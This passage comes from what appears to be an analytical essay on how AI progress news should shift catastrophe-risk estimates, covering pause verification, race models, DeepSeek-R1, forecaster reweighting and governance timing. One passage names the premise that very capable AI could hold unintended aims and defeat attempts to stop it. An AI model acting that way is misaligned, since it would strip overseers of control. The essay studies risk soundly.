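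That makes a pause hard to verify. Outsiders can see a new data center, but they can't easily tell whether its chips are serving customers or testing a better training method. Ideas are much harder to count than chips, but researchers need chips to test them. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log what they use their compute for and publish the totals. In their example, the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research falls from 66% to 20% under the proposal. They admit that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but think that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%.

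A pause could also backfire, as the toy model of takeoff suggested. If a company's compute grows fourfold during a one-year pause, it will resume with four times as much compute for experiments. Christiano's proposal is therefore much more attractive if companies can fix their security in a year than if it takes ten. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks the proposal also requires progress on alignment, which could make the pause even longer.

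Even someone who opposes the pause can use Christiano's reasoning to interpret news about AI capabilities. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the leader can slow down when it needs to and 30% if it can't. Suppose also that the leader has a 50% chance of being able to slow down if its rivals can't copy its methods, and a 20% chance if they can. The risk is then 20% if rivals can't copy the leader's methods and 26% if they can. If a surprising algorithmic advance raises the chance that they can from 50% to 70%, the overall risk estimate rises from 23% to 24.2%.

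That is about the same as the increase of roughly one point from AI arriving a year earlier. A surprise due to a larger training budget would add much less. Part of the increase overlaps with the effect of a tighter race between developers.

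## Unexpected releases by rivals and the race between developers

A leading developer can slow down without being overtaken only if its rivals are far enough behind, so the effect of a surprising advance on risk depends on who makes it. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and willing to use its whole lead for safety work. If the leader makes an unexpected three-month jump, advanced AI will probably come sooner, but the leader now has nine months for that work. If the follower makes the same jump, it only gets closer to a level the leader had already reached. The expected date of advanced AI hardly changes, but the lead shrinks to three months. The follower's jump therefore raises the risk mainly by reducing the time for safety work, which makes advanced AI more dangerous whenever it arrives.

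Rivals may not use the lead they have. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, when one company announces a breakthrough, others feel pressure to respond with their own releases and often cut planned safety evaluations short.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how much safety competing teams would give up. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that this AI works equals the winner's safety level, and if it doesn't work, it causes a disaster. The larger µ is, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners.

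A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the result is simple:

Leader's safety = lead in capability / enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

Suppose the leader is ahead by d and chooses safety s. The runner-up can win only by cutting its safety to just below s − d, which gives it about that chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e), where e is the enmity between them. This is at least as good for the runner-up if s is no higher than d / e, so the leader can raise its safety to that level without being overtaken. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.6 gives a 40% risk of disaster. If a surprise release reveals that the lead is really 0.3, the risk is 70%.

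The paper's best-known result is that knowledge can be dangerous. These are the risks of disaster that its formulas give:

| Setting | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

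In the top row, a team that knows nothing about capabilities can raise its chance of winning by half a point for each point of safety it gives up. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases each point it gives up adds a full point to the risk of disaster. The gain never exceeds the added risk, so both teams take full precautions. Once they know each other's capabilities, the leader takes full precautions only if it is ahead by at least 1, which happens a quarter of the time.

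Adding teams usually raises the risk, and reducing the enmity between them lowers it. The bottom row is an exception to the rule about knowledge, because when skill matters little, teams that know only their own capability always take some risk, whereas a leader that knows it is well ahead takes none.

This result concerns the average effect of knowledge, so a particular piece of news can still lower the risk if it shows that a feared rival is far behind.

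### Rivals that can respond

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed the weaker side to win by luck. They found that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. Otherwise, the benefit when rivals learn they are far apart outweighs the harm when they learn they are close. They expect small leads to matter most when a technology builds incrementally on an existing one, which describes most new language models fairly well.

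In both models, rivals choose their level of safety only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. The firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high enough, they can both keep to the pace of safety research without outside enforcement, because each knows that going faster would set off a race.

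In a middle range, either racing or mutual restraint can last. In one example, two tied firms each earn 0.40 on the model's scale if both hold back and 0.345 if both race. A firm with a small lead that slows down for a while against a rival that never does earns 0.340. A firm therefore gains much more from mutual restraint than it loses by slowing down alone.

Hidden capabilities make restraint harder in this model, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. This is nearly the opposite of the 2013 result. The results differ because firms in this model can react to each other, so knowing a rival's capabilities lets them deter a sprint. In the 2013 model each firm makes a single choice, so knowing that a rival is close only gives the leader a reason to cut corners.

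The number of rivals also matters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. Takeoff here means the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Developers | Share of compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
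|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to it, so only the differences between rows are informative. At any given speed, the total danger doesn't depend on the number of developers, so the rise from 53% to 81% comes entirely from developers racing harder. In this model, a leader three months ahead of a single rival has only a 56% chance of winning the prize. A surprise release that reveals a rival three months behind therefore adds almost as much competition as a rival level with the leader would.

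There is a little evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps that added to their own risk of a setback. Among 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had just made one, and people who fell behind tended to take more risks. But these findings were exploratory, and the planned comparison found no difference in behavior between maximum risks of 60% and 90%. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone.

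### DeepSeek-R1

The best-known surprise from a rival came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model roughly as good as OpenAI's o1. Anyone could download R1's weights.

The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a simple training method. To make an early version called R1-Zero, researchers gave DeepSeek's existing V3 base model problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model tried each problem 16 times, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the average for that problem. The score depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the right format. Accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added training stages to make R1 readable and more helpful.

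The reported cost attracted even more attention. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that R1 cost $294,000 to train, on top of about $6 million for the base model, while rival models are thought to have cost tens of millions. DeepSeek's figures cover only the training of the finished models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America called the base model's figure "misleading" because it left out research, experiments and data.

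Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that even the reported cost of training DeepSeek's V3 was on trend. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. V3 came roughly a year after comparable American models and was worse than them by a factor of two in compute, on an estimate generous to V3, so an eightfold saving would have been normal. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, which fits Amodei's description of "a few $10M's", V3 was only five times cheaper. He concluded that DeepSeek had nearly matched American models that were 7 to 10 months older, for a good deal less money.

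He considered R1 less impressive than V3. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that every company was still spending little on it, and any company with a good base model could briefly catch up. It was new for a Chinese company to be the first to demonstrate the expected fall in costs.

Nvidia's share price fell about 17%. Amodei found this baffling, since companies had always used cheaper training to build better models rather than to buy fewer chips. Chip sales have grown since then, which supports his view. The fall shows that investors were surprised, but it is poor evidence of how close China was.

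Some people took R1 as evidence that American export controls on chips had failed, or had even forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, thought the controls were now more important. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. If China couldn't get that many chips, he thought, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, and he said the controls had never been meant to stop purchases on that scale.

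Skeptics of the chip controls have a stronger case than they did in 2025, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If DeepSeek's chips were all H100s running at 40% of their speed, 50,000 of them could finish a run of that size in about two months. Some of the chips were slower than H100s, but a country doesn't need a million chips for one frontier-sized training run. It may still need that many to run the experiments that make the run worthwhile and to use the finished model widely, so the controls could still preserve a lead.

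R1 should have changed estimates of how far ahead the leading developers were more than it changed timelines, since OpenAI had already shown in September 2024 that the method worked. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a common index. R1's lag was 130 days.

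Suppose someone thought the leading developer was equally likely to be five months or a year ahead, and that a release like R1 was three times as likely if the lead was five months. After the release, they should have been 75% confident in the shorter lead. In the last section's example, the risk was 10% if the leader could slow down when it needed to and 30% if it couldn't. If the leader has a 50% chance of being able to slow down with a year's lead and a 30% chance with five months, the person's overall risk estimate rises from 22% to 23%. It would have risen much more only if they had thought the lead was the main protection against catastrophe.

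### The gap in late 2026

Amodei had predicted that the moment when several companies could make good reasoning models would pass quickly. On Raschka's measure, it has not:

| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 64 days |
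| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 its lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 days had passed without a better open model. This lag is shortest on the day of a release, so anyone who checks it only when a new model comes out will underestimate it.

Mozilla estimates the gap at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that it could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

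Some analysts measure the gap in performance instead. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-run China Daily, put it at around 3%. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 8% lower than the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2. Such percentages depend heavily on the choice of tests and don't show how long the leader could pause without being overtaken.

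A reasonable estimate of the American developers' lead in public models is about three months. Their true lead is probably longer, because they have stronger models that they haven't released. The gap in capability may also be growing even if the lead in time stays the same. If frontier progress has doubled in pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic, three months now covers as much progress as six months used to.

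For safety work, though, the time matters more. In the earlier example, each round of testing and fixing a model took three months, so the public lead would leave time for only one round. An American leader's nearest rival may also well be another American company. A nine-month lead over China would not help much if that company were two months behind and unwilling to wait.

### Whether the race sped up

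According to heise online's *Deepseek-R1*, R1's release led to crisis meetings among DeepSeek's competitors. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, on January 31, but this is not evidence that R1 made the company hurry, because Altman had said in December that the model would arrive around the end of January.

Releases became more frequent. When Amodei wrote his essay, he was still comparing DeepSeek's models with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months earlier. Raschka's figures imply that Claude Fable 5 came out in early June 2026 and the stronger Fable 5.1 twelve weeks later. By December 3, Fable 5.2 had replaced Fable 5.1 at the top.

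Competition is only one possible cause of shorter intervals between releases. If a company releases a model whenever it has made a certain amount of progress, doubling the pace of progress halves the time between releases, even if the company ignores its rivals. Developers can also release more often because reinforcement learning lets them improve a model without pretraining a new one. So shorter intervals are weak evidence of a more intense race. If they are 1.2 times as likely when the race has intensified as when it hasn't, someone who was 50% confident that the race had intensified should raise their confidence to only 55%. Frequent small releases could also be safer than rare large ones, since people can study each step.

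Better evidence would be a shorter time between finishing a model and releasing it, fewer weeks of safety testing, or a larger share of compute for capability research, which METR did not get to check at Anthropic. Several developers have since called for a slower pace, so rivalry has at least not stopped them from discussing one.

### When a near-tie helps

A close race could also make an agreement more attractive. Developers that are nearly tied have less hope of winning by speeding up than one with a long lead, because their rivals can respond in kind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, lasting mutual restraint begins only once the follower has caught up, and a leader may stop and wait for it. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models rival states, also finds that the risk shared by bitter enemies can fall when the one behind catches up.

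*The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the side that is ahead shares some discoveries and the side that is behind gives up a dangerous technology in return. When the rewards of winning are high, the pact works only if the gap is neither too wide nor too narrow, so a near-tie can prevent it from working. Racing can also destroy the openness that restraint depends on. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

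Open weights also let outsiders study the models. DeepSeek submitted R1 to peer review in *Nature*, which is rare for an AI company. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said in a *Nature* news article reprinted by Scientific American that evaluating whether such systems pose risks becomes very hard without this kind of sharing. Another, Subbarao Kambhampati, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. Several of the alignment studies described earlier also relied on open models, including the one that examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model.

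Gan's model suggests that openness could even end the race. If every developer published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and the leading American developers publish much less than DeepSeek did. When only the followers are open, they can learn from one another and keep up, but the leader still has a strong incentive to hurry.

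The possibility of an agreement therefore offsets some of the danger of a shorter lead, but an agreement would have to become much more likely to offset all of it. In the earlier example, the leader's chance of being able to slow down alone falls from 50% to 30%. If there was originally a 5% chance that the rivals would agree to slow down together when the leader couldn't do so alone, and this would be just as safe, the total chance of slowing down was 52.5%. With the shorter lead, the chance of an agreement would have to rise to 32% to keep that total the same. If it rose only to 15%, the risk of catastrophe would go from 19.5% to about 22%.

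## Giving more weight to forecasters who foresaw the progress

News about AI progress is also evidence about the people who tried to predict that progress. If those who worry most about AI foresaw its progress better than those who worry least, they may understand AI better, and their risk estimates may deserve more weight. Someone who relies partly on other people's judgment could then raise their own risk estimate without learning anything new about alignment, takeoff or the race between developers.

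The simplest way to reweight forecasters is to treat each one's beliefs as a hypothesis. Suppose two forecasters seem equally credible, and one gives a result a 40% probability while the other gives it 10%. If the result happens, the first should get four times the weight of the second. If the first puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and the second puts it at 1%, their combined estimate rises from 5.5% to 8.2%.

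This is only justified if the worried forecasters really were more accurate and if skill at forecasting capabilities carries over to forecasting harm.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced the most systematic evidence on both points. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields such as AI, biological risks and nuclear weapons forecast near-term developments and the risk of human extinction, and could earn money for persuading one another. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few of them changed their minds. The median AI expert put the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

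By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters | Experts' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 to 1 |
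| Score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 to 1 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 to 1 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 to 1 |

The experts did better on all four, but they still gave each result less than a 50% chance. Their average probability was 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters.

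Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as bioweapons and clean energy, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did not beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks were all close to zero.

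That seriously weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. The accuracy scores cover other subjects as well as AI, and someone can be good at predicting AI but bad at predicting the price of hydrogen. Luck also has a large effect on scores based on 38 questions, which could hide a real relationship between skill and worry. Comparing individuals' accuracy on AI questions alone would be more informative.

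Comparing experts with superforecasters also indirectly compares people who are worried about AI risk with people who aren't. A commenter on the announcement of the tournament quoted the tournament's report as finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the participants most and least concerned about AI risk. If two people gave a result the same probability, seeing that result is no reason to trust one of them more than the other.

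Some individual cases fit the argument better. Yudkowsky, who is much more worried than most superforecasters, gave an AI at least a 16% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, about seven times the superforecasters' figure. Someone in the same comment thread mentioned that Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record on general questions, had a higher estimate of AI risk than the average superforecaster. Its 13 members had put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no catastrophe came first. But anyone looking for accurate forecasters who are worried, or for ones who are calm, can find some.

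### Reweighting the two groups

Multiplying the experts' four advantages gives about 65 to 1, which is too much weight because all four results depended on how fast language models improved. The table below starts from equal trust in the two groups and shows how the combined estimate of extinction risk from AI changes with the weight given to the four results.

| How much the results count for | Weight on experts | Combined estimate |
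|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 1 | 1.7% |
| One result of average strength | 2.8 to 1 | 2.3% |
| The Olympiad result alone | 3.7 to 1 | 2.4% |
| Two independent results of average strength | 8 to 1 | 2.7% |
| Four independent results | 65 to 1 | just under 3% |

One result of average strength produces about half of the possible increase in the combined estimate. Further success could not raise that estimate above the experts' own 3%. Someone who already puts the risk at 20% would have to lower their estimate to defer to these experts.

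The method of averaging matters about as much as the weights. The table uses ordinary weighted averages. Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead gives very low estimates more influence and produces 1.1% with equal weights and 1.9% with weights based on the Olympiad result alone.

Another reason for caution is that the 3% estimate may not represent AI experts in general. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

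Small probabilities are also hard to state reliably. In a related survey of the public, people estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when asked for odds than when asked for percentages. A member of the institute's staff thought this probably affected the tournament's participants less, since most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But even a much smaller effect could change the estimates more than giving extra weight to the forecasters who foresaw the progress.

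### Capability and harm are separate forecasts

Giving a forecaster more weight gives more weight to all of their beliefs, including those that the evidence doesn't concern. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of advanced AI by 2050 and a 20% chance that it causes a catastrophe if it arrives, so her overall estimate is 18%. Bob's figures are 30% and 2%, which give 0.6%. Alice then turns out to be right about the pace of progress. If Bob adopts her 90% but keeps his own view of the danger, his estimate rises to 1.8%. If he instead gives Alice's overall estimate four times the weight of his own, it rises to 14.5%. Nearly all of that increase comes from trusting her about the danger, which events haven't tested.

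The tournament allows a rough version of this correction. The superforecasters said that their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 would more than quadruple if AGI or similarly transformative AI arrived by 2070. Quadrupling their estimate of 0.38% gives about 1.5%. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of AGI by 2070 was only 13%. Together, these figures imply a risk of about 0.2% if AGI doesn't arrive by then. If recent progress persuaded the superforecasters to raise their 13% to 60%, their estimate of extinction risk would rise to about 1.0%. If they became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, their estimate would still rise only to about 1.5%, half the experts' figure.

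So much of the disagreement is about what happens after advanced AI arrives. The correction also overlaps with the reweighting, and doing both would count the same surprise twice. If the superforecasters became certain of AGI by 2070, the equal-weight average would rise to 2.3%, about the same as it would be if the experts were given extra weight for one result.

### Todd's scoring of recent forecasts

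The tournament's forecasts date from before ChatGPT. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked more recent forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd suggests that anyone who took a leader's prediction of "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have forecast well.

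| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
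| AI solving a major open mathematics problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters on the first two measures, but he still expected much slower progress than occurred. The mathematics forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers. It is a problem for the view that people who foresaw the progress tend to be more worried, because many AI researchers are worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites an AI Impacts survey in which roughly 40% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes.

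The company leaders' record is also hard to use. They see models before anyone else and decide how much to spend on the next ones, so they ought to be good at predicting capabilities, but this doesn't help them much in predicting whether people will be able to control a superintelligence. They also benefit when investors expect rapid progress, so their forecasts may have reflected what they wanted and turned out right by luck. Their specific predictions have sometimes failed. In March 2025, Amodei said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this had probably not come true even at Anthropic.

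Eighteen months is a short period, and many of the forecasts tested the same belief. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and that his forecasts were often halfway between the faster trend and the older one. Someone who bet on the faster trend would have beaten him on several questions just by being right that it would continue.

How accurate forecasters look also depends on which questions they were asked. They look much more accurate on the five benchmarks covered in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Forecasters were fairly close on most of the others, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

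The skeptics might have been more accurate on questions about practical work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, as Todd acknowledges.

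### Forecasters who always expect fast progress

Some people do well in a fast period because they would have predicted fast progress in any period. Suppose a technology advances quickly in one period out of four. A well-calibrated forecaster gives fast progress a 25% chance on every question, and an enthusiast always gives it 50%. If progress is fast on four questions from the same period, the enthusiast appears to deserve 16 times the calibrated forecaster's weight. If it is slow on all four, the enthusiast appears to deserve only about a fifth as much. The calibrated forecaster is the better guide, but in a quarter of periods the results will strongly favor the enthusiast.

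The tournament's climate questions offer a partial check, because climate technology progressed more slowly than forecasters expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did on both AI and climate technology, but were closer to the truth only on AI.

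The climate experts were probably mostly different people from the AI experts, so this doesn't show that any individual is biased toward fast change. But it suggests that people who specialize in a technology tend to expect more from it. If so, some of the AI experts' success may have come from specializing in the technology that happened to take off.

The forecasters best known for worrying about AI have erred in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that progress has been slower than in *AI 2027*, but the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports having forecast in January that the longest time horizon at 50% reliability would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March it was about 12 hours, up from about five when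 she made the forecast, although the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Because she underestimated progress, her mistake is hard to explain as a habit of predicting fast change.

### Whether the skill carries over to harm

There is a good argument that some of it should. According to the commenter who described the tournament's short-range agreement, participants disagreed about AI risk mainly over whether to reason from the details of AI or from how similar cases had turned out. Superforecasters usually rely heavily on past cases. If that habit made them underestimate AI's progress because AI is exceptional, it may also make them underestimate its dangers.

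But forecasting a test score is very different from forecasting human extinction. AI researchers publish new scores every month, so a forecaster can extend a trend, see the result and correct the method, but nobody has been able to practice this way on extinction. The record on ordinary questions also gives reason for caution about important ones. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

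AI forecasters raise the same question. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds. He mentions conditional forecasts, which predict what would follow if some event happened. The probability of catastrophe if AI arrives early is one such forecast.

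*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), by the tournament's organizers, reports signs that people reason differently about the distant future than about the next few years. Strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not particularly extreme short-range ones. The paper suggests that people may look more freely for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon embarrass them. This could also apply to forecasters who worry less about AI, since neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion.

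High estimates of risk also rest on premises that no benchmark has tested, usually that training will leave very capable AI with aims its developers didn't intend, that nobody will correct this in time, and that the AI will be able to defeat attempts to stop it. Experiments on current models provide evidence about the first two premises, but forecasts of mathematics scores don't. Low estimates rest on equally untested premises, such as that developers will notice the problem and stop. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. That may be because the arguments for concern are persuasive, or because people who are already worried are more likely to study them.

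### A weighting that points the other way

Because nobody can check forecasts for 2100 yet, the tournament also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts. The idea was that doing this well requires understanding the other side's position. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports how estimates of extinction from any cause by 2100 varied with this ability:

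| Group | Best fifth at predicting others' forecasts | Worst fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% |

The median estimates for the two full groups were 1% and 6%, which average 3.5%. Using only the fifth of each group who best understood their opponents lowers the average to about 0.75%, a cut of almost four-fifths. Giving weight to the AI results would instead raise the estimate.

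However, understanding other people's opinions is not the same as being right. People tend to overestimate how much others agree with them, so someone with an unusual view is likely to do badly on this measure even if the view is correct. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it, as this tendency would lead them to do. Actual accuracy on AI questions seems a better guide, even though those questions concern capabilities.

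### How much weight the record can bear

Better evidence may come by 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. If he does, that alone would favor the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, that would favor the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1. Either result would still mainly concern capabilities. In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for short-range questions whose answers would do more to change people's views of the risk. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the institute's plan to identify the panelists who were most accurate about AI progress and see what they believe about other topics. That would test whether people who foresaw the progress are more worried about the risk more directly than comparing experts with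 superforecasters does.

Until then, the four AI results seem to count for about as much as one result of average strength. If the skill behind them fully carried over to forecasting harm, the combined estimate of extinction from AI would rise from 1.7% to 2.3%. If there were an even chance that it carried over, the estimate would rise to about 2.0%. The increase in percentage points is larger when the forecasters disagree more. Someone who had trusted two forecasters equally, one at 20% and the other at 1%, would raise their average from 10.5% to about 12.8% based on the same record.

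## What being surprised says about governing AI

Forecasts as far off as those in the 2022 tournament are a problem for governments, because legislators rely on forecasts when they decide, years ahead, which systems a law will cover and when its duties will begin. If the forecasts are poor, laws will often cover the wrong systems or take effect at the wrong time. A government that missed the last jump in capabilities may also miss the next change, whether progress speeds up or slows down. A surprise can therefore justify a higher risk estimate even for someone whose expected date for advanced AI hasn't moved.

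### Spread and average

Suppose experts expect advanced AI in six years, and a government needs three years to prepare. If the experts' errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two years, there is about a 7% chance that AI arrives before the government is ready. If the standard deviation is four years, the chance rises to about 23%, although the expected date is the same. The wider spread also makes very late arrival more likely, but extra years do little to help a government that is already prepared.

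The 23% is somewhat too high, because a normal curve that wide puts nearly 7% of its probability on dates that have already passed. Excluding those dates lowers it to 17%. If the risk of catastrophe is 30% when the government is unready and 10% when it is ready, the wider spread raises the overall risk from 11.3% to 13.4%.

How far a surprise should widen the spread depends on its size. Suppose someone thinks the standard deviation of AI forecasts is equally likely to be two years or four, and then a milestone arrives four years early. A miss that large is 2.2 times as probable with the larger standard deviation, so they should now be 69% confident that the standard deviation is four years. Their estimate of the chance of being unready rises from about 12% to 14%, which adds 0.4 points to the overall risk. But if the milestone had been only two years early, they should have trusted forecasts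 slightly more, because a miss of that size is more probable with the smaller standard deviation. In this example, a miss should widen the spread only if it exceeds about 2.7 years.

Poor forecasting should make people with very short timelines more optimistic that governments will be ready in time. If someone expects AI in two years with a standard deviation of six months, a government that needs three years to prepare has a 2% chance of being ready. With a standard deviation of one year, the chance is 16%.

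### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Several months before ChatGPT came out, researchers at Anthropic pointed out that a language model's overall skill at predicting text improves very regularly with its size, its data and the compute used to train it (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*). Developers could therefore estimate roughly how much a bigger training run would improve that skill, but nobody could tell in advance which particular things the bigger model would be able to do. The predictable improvement encourages companies to invest in bigger models even though it is hard for anyone to prepare for the results.

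"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" says that a model's overall performance is easier to predict than its specific abilities, just as seasonal averages are much easier to predict than the weather on a particular day. In one of its examples, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% with 13 billion parameters and 80% with the full 175 billion. DeepMind's Gopher made a similar jump on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, where guessing would get 25%. Its smaller versions scored under 30%, and the largest scored 60%.

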